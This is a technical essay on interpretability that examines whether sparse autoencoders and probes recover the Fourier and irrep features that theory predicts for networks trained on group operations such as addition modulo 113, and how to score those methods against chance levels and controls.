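where χ_ρ(h) is the trace of ρ's matrix for h and the star means complex conjugate. In words, translate the list by every group element h, weight each translated copy by the conjugate trace, and add them up. If an irrep differs from its mirror image, the two projections belong together. For frequency k modulo p, their sum is (2/p) Σ_h cos(2πkh/p) F(g − h).

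The isotypic energy of F in ρ is ‖P_ρ F‖²/‖F‖², computed after subtracting the mean of F. It lies between 0 and 1, and the energies for all non-trivial irreps add up to 1. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) also defines it for a plane, as the average of the energies of two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. Any such pair gives the same result. The paper uses isotypic energy to study embeddings of musical chords.

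Suppose a latent fires for only one answer, such as the identity among the six permutations of three objects. Its list is a 1 followed by five zeros. After subtracting the mean of 1/6, the squared length is 5/6. The sign contributes 1/6 and the triangle 4/6, so the isotypic energies are 1/5 and 4/5. This latent is very easy for a person to label, and it describes the task correctly, but it doesn't reveal any of the network's derived features. Its energy is spread over every irrep in proportion to the size of the irrep's isotypic component, as it is for a one-answer latent in any group.

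Before scoring, the researcher also needs to know the highest score that a correct latent can reach. A latent that perfectly copies a single-frequency ReLU neuron has an isotypic energy of about 0.95, because the ReLU adds some energy at multiples of the frequency. The SAE's own ReLU can lower the score further. Suppose that a latent's value before the cutoff is a pure wave in a + b. Its activation has an energy of 0.84 at the right frequency if it fires on half of the inputs, and 0.46 if it fires on a quarter of them. SAE training favors latents that fire rarely, so a latent could have exactly the right direction and still score poorly. To detect this, the researcher can score the value before the cutoff as well as the activation. If the value before the cutoff scores high and the activation scores low, the SAE has found the direction, but sparsity has distorted the signal.

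The researcher should also report the fraction of the variance of f(a, b) that survives the averaging, which is the Fourier fraction of a single latent. Otherwise, a latent that mostly responds to the left input could score well on the small part of its response that depends on the product.

### Why one fixed direction cannot be the right answer

In tests with planted features, the experimenter knows each feature's direction and can compare it with a latent by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. With derived features, this comparison would mark correct answers as wrong. In modular addition, a wave can have any phase, so one neuron may have the weights cos(2π·5a/113) and another sin(2π·5a/113). Both have frequency 5, which the theorem allows, but their cosine similarity is 0.

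Larger irreps allow more equally correct answers, because an irrep's matrices can be written in any basis and each basis gives a different set of entry functions on the group. Storan and colleagues work through this freedom for word embeddings. Changing to an equivalent version of the irrep rotates the functions among themselves, and so does changing the basis among directions of equal strength. Relabelling which element counts as the identity adds no further freedom. All of these changes stay inside the isotypic component, so they don't change the isotypic energy, but they can change a cosine completely. For example, the largest irrep of the permutations of five objects has an isotypic component with 36 dimensions. Two random vectors from that component have an average squared cosine of 1/36, so a typical cosine between two equally correct answers is about 0.17.

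Another option is to rotate the prediction to fit the data and then compute the cosine. Storan and colleagues do this for the names of the months. They predict that the embeddings lie on circles, and they obtain an average cosine of 0.96. When they shuffled the months and fitted again, the average was still 0.35. Fitting a rotation also raises the score of a wrong answer, so a fitted cosine can't be interpreted without a shuffled comparison.

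Isotypic energy is more lenient than the theorem because every list in the component scores 1, whereas under the theorem training reduces a neuron's matrix to rank one. A researcher can add the ratio of the second singular value to the first as a stricter test of latents that are supposed to match single neurons. This test would wrongly penalize latents that combine several neurons with the same irrep, because a sum of rank-one matrices usually has rank above one.

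A full score also has to count what the method missed. For each irrep in the answer key, the researcher can check whether any single latent has most of its energy there. Checking whether some weighted sum of latents reproduces the irrep would be too easy a test. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network's hidden activations can already span every function of a + b while its features are still changing, and a large enough dictionary would pass the test by spanning those functions too.

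### Chance levels and the choice of group

A random list has some energy in every isotypic component. Subtracting the mean leaves |G| − 1 dimensions, so the list's expected share of energy in a component is the component's dimension divided by |G| − 1. Storan and colleagues divide by |G| instead. This makes little difference for their 24 chords (0.167 instead of 0.174), but it matters for a small group.

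| Group | Elements | Component | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of three objects | 6 | Triangle, d = 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Non-commutative group of 21 elements | 21 | Both irreps with d = 3 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Permutations of five objects | 120 | Largest irrep, d = 6 | 36/119 ≈ 0.30 |
| Symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon | 118 | Any irrep with d = 2 | 4/117 ≈ 0.034 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 | One frequency | 2/112 ≈ 0.018 |

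The permutations of three objects are good for explaining irreps but unsuitable for this test, because about 46 percent of random lists have an energy above 0.9 in the triangle. The group of 21 elements is even less suitable, because its two irreps of dimension 3 are mirror images and fill 18 of the 20 remaining dimensions. This weakens part of the evidence for the theorem, because He and colleagues used that group for their main experiment on non-commutative groups. A plot in which a neuron's weight lies almost entirely in the larger pair of irreps is close to what random weights would give. Their measurements of rank and alignment are much less likely to arise by chance.

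For the permutations of five objects, a random list has an energy of about 0.30 in the largest irrep, give or take 0.06, so a latent at 0.9 would stand out.

Addition modulo 113 discriminates far better, although the researcher will normally look for each latent's best frequency, and the highest of the 56 energies is above their average. For a random list, the energies are distributed like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at 55 random points. If the stick has length 1, the longest piece has an average length of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/56)/56, or about 0.08. Among 1,000 random lists, the chance that any list has an energy above 0.23 at any frequency is below 5 percent.

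Modular addition is a limited test because its irreps are so simple. Each frequency has only a strength and a phase, so the test doesn't cover the matrices that make other groups interesting. The symmetry group of a regular polygon with many sides is a good compromise. With 59 sides, the group is non-commutative and has 29 irreps of dimension 2, each with a chance level of 0.034. It also passes Morwani and colleagues' trace test, so their maximum-margin theorem applies if the network has at least 466 neurons.

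These figures assume that every list is equally likely, but the directions in a trained network's activation space are more restricted. Rangamani's network mainly used six frequencies. If they were equally strong, a random direction in its activations would have an average energy of 0.41 at its best frequency, five times the figure for a random list. A method could reach that level without learning anything. The researcher should therefore also score random directions in the same network's activations, and treat the group's chance level as a minimum.

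### The neurons as a competitor

In a network that meets the theorems' assumptions, the hidden neurons a researcher would give an SAE already have isotypic energies close to 1. A method that returned its input unchanged would therefore get a nearly perfect score, and the same score from an SAE would show only that the SAE had not made the features worse.

A dictionary could still improve on the neurons by using fewer latents. The 1,024-neuron network in the paper by He and colleagues has well over a hundred neurons for each of its seven frequencies. The expansion of (cos x + cos y)² shows that the activations of all the neurons with one frequency are combinations of a constant and four waves. Because each wave can have any phase, these activations span at most eight dimensions besides the constant. A dictionary that covered each frequency with about eight latents, without mixing frequencies,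 would describe the network much more compactly than its neurons do.

Alternatively, the researcher can remove the neurons' advantage by multiplying every activation vector by the same secret random rotation matrix before giving the activations to the method. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so no information is lost, but each coordinate becomes a mixture of all the neurons and scores no better than a random direction. An SAE should do about as well as before, since neither its reconstruction error nor its sparsity penalty depends on the choice of axes. If a method's score drops sharply after the rotation, the method was relying on the neuron axes.

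A version of this problem arises naturally in embeddings, because the theorems about hidden neurons give no reason for individual coordinates of an embedding to have a single frequency. But the singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, is a competing way to solve it. It splits a matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. Rangamani applied it to the unembedding and found that the 12 important directions formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. An SAE that separated the frequencies there would have done no better than this calculation, which needs no training.

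The frequencies were harder to separate in the same network's embedding. Its strongest singular direction combined frequencies 47 and 29, at about 70 and 30 percent of the energy in the leading terms, and Rangamani found no clear match between directions and frequencies in the other layers either. This is probably because singular directions are only well defined when their strengths differ, so frequencies of similar strength can mix. The Fourier transform still shows which six frequencies are present. A method that separated them in such a layer would therefore find known features that neither the coordinates nor the singular directions reveal.

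## Do sparse autoencoders recover features of this kind?

A brief search found no published study that trained an SAE on a network that computes modular addition or another group operation and scored its latents against the predicted irreps. The nearest evidence comes from SAEs trained on synthetic data arranged in circles and other shapes, and from calculations of which solutions the sparsity penalty favors.

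The closest study of an actual group network is *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which applies the feature-finding technique of that name, instead of an SAE, to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. To label a feature, the researchers record its value for all 113² input pairs and take the Fourier transform over both inputs. Most of the terms tend to be zero, so a few frequencies are enough to describe the feature.

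### Features that never switch off

Derived features don't fit the linear representation hypothesis, because each spans several directions and is often active. In modular addition, each frequency needs a plane, because a wave of arbitrary phase is a combination of a cosine and a sine. Larger irreps, of dimension d, can take up as many as d² dimensions.

Frequency k places the number a on a circle in its plane, at an angle of 2πka/p. Every point on the circle is the same distance from the center, so the feature is equally strong on every input. The same is true of larger irreps in a suitable basis, where the squares of the matrix entries always add up to d. Even a single wave's absolute value falls below a tenth of its peak on only about 6 percent of inputs.

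The network also uses its frequencies together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation to a majority vote among waves with different frequencies and phases. In Rangamani's network, which mainly used six frequencies, all six circles are therefore present on every input, whereas benchmarks with planted features switch on a few features at a time.

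In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define what it means for a feature to need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into two parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds. A circle with evenly spread points is irreducible.

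This definition does not separate a group network's frequencies. They always occur together, and when p is prime, a number's position on one circle determines its position on all the others. The theorems separate the frequencies by how they change when the group acts on the inputs, but an ordinary SAE receives no information about the group.

### One circle

For a single frequency, the points (cos θ, sin θ) lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE can reconstruct this circle exactly with two latents. One has direction (1, 0) and activation 1 + cos θ, and the other has direction (0, 1) and activation 1 + sin θ. The 1s are needed because activations cannot be negative, and a bias of (−1, −1) cancels them. Each latent is zero at only one point on the circle, so both are almost always active.

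Four latents can rebuild the circle without a bias term if they point right, left, up and down. Each fires on half of the circle, and two are active at a time. With more latents, an ideal encoder could rebuild every point from the two nearest directions. For n evenly spaced latents, where n is at least 4, the activations would add up to tan(π/n)/(π/n) on average. The usual sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum.

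| Latents | Part of the circle on which each fires | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and a bias | All | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1/12 | 1.01 |

All four dictionaries rebuild the circle perfectly, but the penalty is lower when more latents share the work. (With more than four latents, a real SAE can only approximate the ideal activations, because its encoder applies a single ReLU to each latent.)

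Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 and 10 latents on points spread uniformly around a circle. With 2 latents, both were active on every input, and the bias shifted the circle back to the origin. With 10 latents, the bias was close to zero, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents were active at a time. Rotating all the directions together would have worked equally well.

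Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of several sizes, including 4, 8 and 24 latents, on the same kind of data. They found that the loss kept falling slightly as each latent covered a smaller arc of the circle, a pattern they call tiling, and leveled off only once there were dozens of latents.

Tiling worsens the scoring problem that a latent's cutoff creates. If the cutoff lets a wave fire on only a twelfth of the circle, the wave's isotypic energy at the correct frequency is about 0.15, even though the latent's direction lies in the correct plane.

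### Several circles at once

Engels and colleagues also trained an SAE with 64 latents on data from two circles, which lay in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Each data point was equally likely to come from either circle. The latents that stayed in use lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. The researchers then grouped the latents into two clusters based on the angles between their directions. The clusters matched the planes exactly, and reconstructing the data from one cluster at a time recovered the original circles almost perfectly.

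If an SAE did the same in a group network, a researcher could sort its latents by frequency and compare them with the theorem. But the two artificial circles never appeared in the same data point, whereas the circles in a group network always do. A calculation suggests that this difference matters a great deal, though this is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

An embedding for addition modulo 113 might have six equally strong frequencies, each with a circle of radius 1. At least two dictionaries would rebuild all 113 vectors exactly. One has four latents for each circle, and the other has one latent for each number, pointing in the direction of that number's vector.

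| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four per circle | 24 | 12 | 7.64 |
| One per number | 113 | 1 | 2.45 |

A ReLU latent can pick out a single number because all the vectors have the same length, so each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. With one latent per number, the activations for each vector sum to its length, √6 or about 2.45. No dictionary of unit-length directions can rebuild the vectors exactly with a smaller sum. Tiling each circle more finely would only reduce that method's sum from 7.64 to about 6. The sparsity penalty therefore favors one latent per number if the SAE has at least 113 latents. Each of these latents mixes all six frequencies equally, so no clustering algorithm could sort them by frequency.

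Reconstruction quality can't show whether an SAE has recovered the Fourier features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that the Fourier waves span the same (p − 1)-dimensional space of functions of a + b as a set of indicators, each of which is 1 for a single sum and 0 for the rest (with the mean then subtracted). An SAE could use either set, and the sparsity penalty favors the indicators.

However, the researcher could tell the two dictionaries apart by leaving some numbers out of the SAE's training data. Latents that tile the circles would still reconstruct the activations for those numbers, because they lie on the same circles, while a dictionary with one latent per number would have no latent for them.

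The prediction is weaker for the hidden layer, where activations depend on both inputs. A dictionary with one latent per pair of numbers modulo 113 would need 12,769 latents. A smaller dictionary would need latents that fire for many pairs, and the calculation doesn't show whether those latents would correspond to the frequencies.

### What tiling costs

Michaud and colleagues were mainly concerned that an SAE might use up its latents on common features and miss rare ones. They treat training as a problem of allocating latents to features. Feature i occurs on a fraction p_i of inputs, and giving it n_i latents leaves a loss of L_i(n_i). In an ideal SAE with N latents, the numbers n_i minimize the total loss Σ p_i L_i(n_i). This model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

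If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, each needs only one latent, and an SAE with N latents finds the N most common features. Suppose instead that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because adding latents to common features reduces the loss more than using them to find new ones.

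Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. With that β and α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. A single feature whose loss falls slowly can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

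What an SAE learns depends on the shape of the feature. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. For a circle, that means four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. This is probably because a latent with a narrow arc needs a cutoff, and one cutoff can't work for points at different distances. The four-latent dictionary has no cutoff, so its activations grow with the distance.

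The researchers think it more realistic for distances from the center to vary, and they leave open whether SAEs trained on real models waste latents in this way. In a group network's embedding, however, each number has only one vector, and all points on a frequency's circle are the same distance from its center. The derived features therefore have the geometry that encourages tiling. These features are not rare, but some can be weak, so an SAE with limited capacity might tile the strongest frequencies and miss the weakest.

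### Regrouping the latents

A circle is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied a wider range of manifolds. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it, with no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They contrast this with shattering, in which different latents cover separate regions, and with dilution, in which many overlapping latents cover the manifold but no small group is enough.

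In one experiment, researchers placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of them. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with around four active latents, the same as the number of manifolds in each data point. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, the SAEs showed dilution.

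Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in a language model too. They trained SAEs of five designs on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and looked at concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and color. Adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction of a concept well beyond the number of dimensions its manifold occupied. The information was present, but the SAEs had spread it over many partly redundant latents.

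The study also tested ways to regroup the latents. The researchers took the top three latents for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperatures) and checked whether different similarity measures would group them by concept. Cosine similarity between the latents' directions, which had worked for the artificial circles, did not. Measuring how often one latent fired when another did worked better. An Ising model also worked well. After accounting for the other latents, it gives each pair a coupling that is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The comparison covers only nine latents, but the failure of cosine similarity makes sense, because latents covering distant parts of a manifold can point in very different directions.

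These measures might also work for a group network if the SAE tiled each circle separately. Latents on different parts of the same circle would not fire together, while latents on different circles would fire almost independently. The measures couldn't help if the SAE had one latent per number, because no two latents would ever fire together.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different designs. The directions of their latents were only weakly related across SAEs, but their activations for points on one manifold agreed closely. This supports scoring SAEs by isotypic component instead of by individual directions.

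### SAEs with other assumptions

A different type of SAE might do better. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of an SAE's encoder determines which features the SAE can find. A latent in a standard ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates inputs with the concept from those without it. JumpReLU, which raises the cutoff for firing, has the same limitation. TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents, can separate concepts by their angle, but it works best if the concepts all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues mention circular features, such as the days of the week, as a case that flat boundaries don't suit.

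All three designs have a more basic problem with a group network. Every learned frequency is present on every input, so no boundary can separate inputs with a frequency from inputs without it. With TopK, the choice of k could also decide the result. The SAE needs about 12 active latents to reconstruct six circles separately, so it can't do this with a smaller k, but even k = 1 would be enough for it to use one latent per number.

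Another approach gives the SAE information about the symmetry. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that an ordinary SAE may need separate latents for the same object in different orientations. They train an SAE to produce the same latents for an image and its rotated copies. Separately, they fit a matrix **M** that turns the network's activations for an image into its activations for the rotated image.

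Erdogan and Lucic first tested this on planted features. Their data had 16 dimensions and between 8 and 32 features, and a matrix of known order transformed the features. As the number of features grew, the equivariant SAEs recovered them better than ordinary SAEs, even though they reconstructed the data less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs had learned directions that helped reconstruct the data but didn't match any true feature.

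They then tested networks trained on images. On artificial images of simple shapes, the fitted matrices explained at least 97 percent of the variance in the transformed activations. They also trained probes to detect whether an image contained a certain shape in a certain orientation, using reconstructions from only a few latents. With four latents and images that could be rotated or flipped, the probes' F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.37 for an ordinary SAE and 0.73 for the best equivariant one.

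In a network for modular addition, the same idea would produce latents that carry no information. Adding 1 repeatedly turns any number into any other, so all 113 numbers are shifted copies of one number, and an SAE with the same latents for every copy would have the same latents for every input. The useful information would all be in the matrix **M** for adding 1. In the plane of frequency k, this matrix is a rotation by 2πk/113, so its eigenvalues would give the frequencies. The researcher would recover the irreps, but through linear algebra instead of sparsity, and only after supplying the group.

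### Cosets as sparse features

In non-Abelian groups, an SAE might find cosets instead of irreps. This too is a mathematical prediction that no experiment with SAEs has confirmed. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects can be divided into five cosets of 24, according to where each permutation sends the first object. If one latent fires for each coset, exactly one of the five is on for any permutation, so the latents are sparse and easy to label.

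They also agree with the theorem. Once the mean is subtracted, the list of activations for such a latent lies entirely in the isotypic component of a 4-dimensional irrep, so its isotypic energy is 1. There are 25 such latents, one for each pair of object and destination, and only five are active on any input. Together they span the irrep's whole isotypic component and the constant, so they are a sparse description of the same feature that the irrep describes.

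Smaller cosets fire less often, but they combine several irreps.

| Latent fires for | Fraction of permutations | Highest isotypic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 1/2 | 1 (sign) |
| Permutations with one chosen object in a chosen place | 1/5 | 1 (an irrep with d = 4) |
| Permutations with two chosen objects in chosen places | 1/20 | 0.42 (the same irrep) |
| A single permutation | 1/120 | 0.30 (the irrep with d = 6) |

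If the embedding has several irreps and all its vectors have the same length, one latent per permutation gives the lowest sparsity penalty, just as one latent per number does in modular addition. An SAE with fewer than 120 latents would need to share them between permutations, and cosets are a natural way to group the permutations. The SAE's score against the theorem would then depend on its dictionary size and penalty strength, even if the network stayed the same.

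Some irreps would also be harder to recover than others. The indicators of a subgroup's cosets span a space with one dimension per coset. For a coset latent to have all its energy in the largest irrep, this space would have to consist of the constant and between one and six copies of the irrep, which has dimension 6. The number of cosets would then be 7, 13, 19, 25, 31 or 37. None of these divides 120, the order of the group, so no such latent exists. An SAE made of coset latents could therefore score perfectly on one irrep but not on another, even if the network used both equally well.

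This complicates the dispute between Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. over whether such networks use irreps or cosets. An SAE with latents for cosets would seem to support Stander et al., but the sparsity penalty could produce these latents even if the network computes with irreps.

### What a failure would mean

If someone ran the test and found one latent per number, a defender of SAEs could fairly reply that the test was outside the scope of SAEs, because the derived features don't fit the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE that returned something other than those features would have followed its training objective correctly. Bhalla and colleagues similarly attribute many of the disappointing results for SAEs on language models to a mismatch between interpretations based on single directions and the curved shapes of the representations.

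However, researchers who apply an SAE to a language model don't know in advance whether its features are sparse. In this example, the usual checks would not detect that the sparsity assumption is wrong. A dictionary with one latent per number would have perfect reconstruction, a single active latent on each input, and labels that are easy to write and verify, such as "fires on 37". Someone who trusted those results would probably conclude that the network stores a separate entry for each number, and would miss the waves it uses to add.

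The strength of this objection depends on what people claim SAEs do. A failure on modular addition would not refute the claim that SAEs find rarely active directions where these exist, but one clear failure would refute the broader claim that an SAE lists whatever features a network uses.

The result would also depend on how the SAE failed. If it tiled each circle separately, its directions would still lie in the correct planes but would need to be grouped. If its latents mixed the frequencies, they would not reveal the derived features at all.

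Researchers could make the test fairer by training one network on many different groups, with an extra input to indicate which group applies. Each group's features would then be active on only a few inputs, which fits the sparsity assumption behind SAEs. But the frequencies of any one group would still be active together, so the penalty could favor one latent per number within that group. The theorems don't cover such a network, so researchers would have to check its weights before using its irreps as ground truth.

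## What can a probe show when the true features are known?

Unlike an SAE, which has to find a network's features without labels, a probe is trained to predict a feature that the researcher chooses. In a group network, the researcher can train a probe on each irrep directly, for instance on the wave cos(2π·6a/113) for frequency 6 in addition modulo 113. Because the true features are known, the researcher can also check when a probe's success means that the network uses the feature.

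### Embeddings that fit any label

Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 gives each number an embedding with 128 entries, and these embeddings are the rows of a matrix **E**. A linear probe with weights **w** outputs the list **Ew**, with one value per number. If the 113 rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then **Ew** = **y** has a solution for every list **y**. The probe can therefore fit a predicted wave, a list that marks the prime numbers, or the results of 113 coin flips equally well. Random vectors are almost always linearly independent when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. The probe would therefore do just as well on an untrained network, so its success on the embeddings is no evidence about the features.

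Leaving some numbers out of the probe's training helps if the network has few frequencies. An embedding made of six frequencies, like those in Rangamani's network, occupies only 12 dimensions, so a probe trained on 100 numbers could read any of the six waves correctly on the other 13. Even trained on all 113, it would explain on average only 12/112, or about 11 percent, of the variance of coin flips. But if an embedding had all 56 frequencies at equal strength, its vectors would all be equally far apart. The probe with the smallest weights that fit 100 numbers would predict the average of their target values for each of the other 13, even when the target was a wave that the network uses.

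A trained embedding may also contain faint traces of other frequencies, which ordinary regression can amplify. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe gives to each principal component, one of the perpendicular directions into which a standard method splits the activations by variance:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is the component's variance and n is the number of examples. λ sets the penalty on large weights, and is zero in ordinary regression and positive in ridge regression.

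For example, one component might be a wave of frequency 6 with amplitude 1, and another a wave of frequency 10 with amplitude 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the smaller component a weight of 1,000 and recovers frequency 10 perfectly. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.01 reduces that weight to about 0.05, and the probe then explains only 0.01 percent of the variance of frequency 10, but still over 99.9 percent for frequency 6.

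### Held-out pairs and control labels

The hidden layer is a harder test because addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs and the layer has only 512 neurons. A linear probe can therefore explain, on average, at most 4 percent of the variance of labels drawn at random for each pair. On held-out pairs it can be expected to explain none, because random labels on some pairs carry no information about the others.

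However, many properties of a pair (a, b) depend only on its sum, which has just 113 possible values. In a network with all 56 frequencies, the waves span every function of a + b, so a linear probe can read even whether the sum is prime. The probe will also succeed on held-out pairs, because the same weights are correct for every pair. Success on held-out pairs can therefore rule out memorization of pairs, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property in its computation.

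Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. They then subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one, and called the difference selectivity. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and the random labels with 71.2 percent. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so nearly all of its success could have come from memorizing words.

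*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea to regression probes. It shuffles the targets and reports how much lower the error is on the real targets, as a fraction of the error on the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Success depended partly on the state's position in the chain, so one control also shuffles the labels, but only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control.

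According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In a network with all 56 frequencies, a probe could read random labels for the 113 sums as perfectly as it reads a predicted wave, so its selectivity would be zero even though the network contains the waves. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar problem in language models. A probe that other tests had favored reached 74.48 percent on a control task, which led the researchers to question whether random labels rule out information in the representation itself.

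### Reading a year from waves

A probe can also read a quantity that no principal component of the embedding tracks. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the geometry of word embeddings from how often words occur together. For words that stand for evenly spaced times, such as years, they predict that each principal component is a wave. A wave rises and falls, so it can't encode the year by itself, but a probe can add several waves to approximate a straight line:

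x ≈ (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …), for x between −1 and 1.

They prove a bound on the error for words arranged in a closed cycle, provided that slower waves are at least as strong as faster ones. With one coordinate and very many words, the best linear probe on the first r components leaves a fraction ε² of the coordinate's variance unexplained, where

ε²(r) ≤ (6/π²) / (r/2 − 1/2).

Each frequency takes up two components, a sine and a cosine. The exact formula gives an unexplained fraction of 39 percent with one frequency, 24 percent with two and 6 percent with ten.

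Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia-trained embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. For each number of components, they ran 100 trials, each time fitting an ordinary regression to 60 random years and testing it on the rest. Years don't form a cycle, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. Once the probe had as many components as training years, the test error peaked. The training error quickly vanished, because with that many dimensions the training embeddings are linearly independent and the probe can fit any labels.

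The formula also applies to a probe for a number's ordinary size, from 0 to 112, in a network that adds modulo 113. The probe would explain about 91 percent of the variance in size if the network had learned frequencies 1 to 6, but about 2 percent with the six frequencies in Rangamani's network, which are mostly higher. The probe's success would therefore depend on which frequencies the network learned, even though both networks could add by the same method, which does not use size.

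### Removing what the probe reads

In the ideal network with squared activations, each neuron's waves in a − b and a + b are equally strong. A linear probe can recover both on held-out pairs, and a ridge penalty penalizes both equally. An intervention can distinguish them because the output weights match only the wave in a + b. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread, the contributions from a − b cancel when the network adds them up.

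For addition modulo 7 with all three frequencies at equal strength, the theory predicts what should happen when a researcher removes each wave from the hidden layer:

| Waves removed | Score of right answer | Best wrong score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −0.50 | 3.50 |
| a − b, all three frequencies | 3 | −0.50 | 3.50 |
| a + b, frequency 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| a + b, frequencies 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
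| a + b, all three frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network would answer every question correctly until the last a + b wave was gone, so the researcher has to measure the scores as well as the accuracy. These calculations assume an ideal network. In a real one, uneven phases would make the cancellation incomplete, so removing a − b would have a small effect.

A good intervention should change the feature it targets and leave other features alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests interventions on language models for both requirements. If a researcher replaces the part of the activation for Paris that encodes its continent with the same part for Tokyo, the model should output "Asia" when asked for the continent, but still output "French" when asked for the language. A group network allows a stricter test, because the theory predicts how much every score should change.

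Emneby and colleagues show that an accurate probe can do very badly on such a test. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate exactly the correct belief about the current state and the correct prediction for any belief. An ordinary regression probe read the belief with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, against 0.004 for a ridge probe. But when they used each probe to shift the activations towards a new belief, the error in the network's predictions was 0.214 with the ordinary probe and 0.002 with the ridge probe. A single direction, along which the activations barely varied, accounted for 91.5 percent of the ordinary probe's squared weight. This makes steering fail for the reason shown in the example with frequency 10. When a weight is 1,000, moving the activation by only 0.001 changes the probe's reading by 1,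 and the network barely responds.

More data would not have solved the problem, because the probes had trained on every sequence of up to eight symbols. In a separate test on held-out sequences, the ordinary probe was still the more accurate of the two but had almost no effect on the network. In the language model Llama-2-7B, intervening along the ordinary probe's direction for a person's birth year did not reduce the error, while using a ridge probe's direction roughly halved it. But Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect in interventions, and they don't claim that ridge regression alone will find the directions a network uses.

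Interventions on other language models have also distinguished what a probe can read from what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE latents. Removing latents that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random latents flipped 1 percent. The comparison depends on the SAE.

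In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Using probes, they found the months arranged in a circle, which suggests that the model adds modulo 12. Using interventions, they showed that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February.

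### Measuring false positives

With derived features, a researcher can also measure how often a probe finds features that are absent. The researcher lists features that the network lacks, trains a probe on each, and counts how many probes pass the usual standard for success. Planted features allow the same count in synthetic activations, but nobody has a list of absent features for a language model.

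In an embedding with six frequencies, the other 50 can serve as the absent features. If each of the 50 left a trace with height 0.001, ordinary regression would detect them all, a false-positive rate of 100 percent. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.01 would detect none of them, but the same penalty would make weak real features harder to detect. For a frequency with height 0.1, the probe would explain only about 56 percent of the variance. A researcher who knows which features are real could choose a penalty that balances the two kinds of error.

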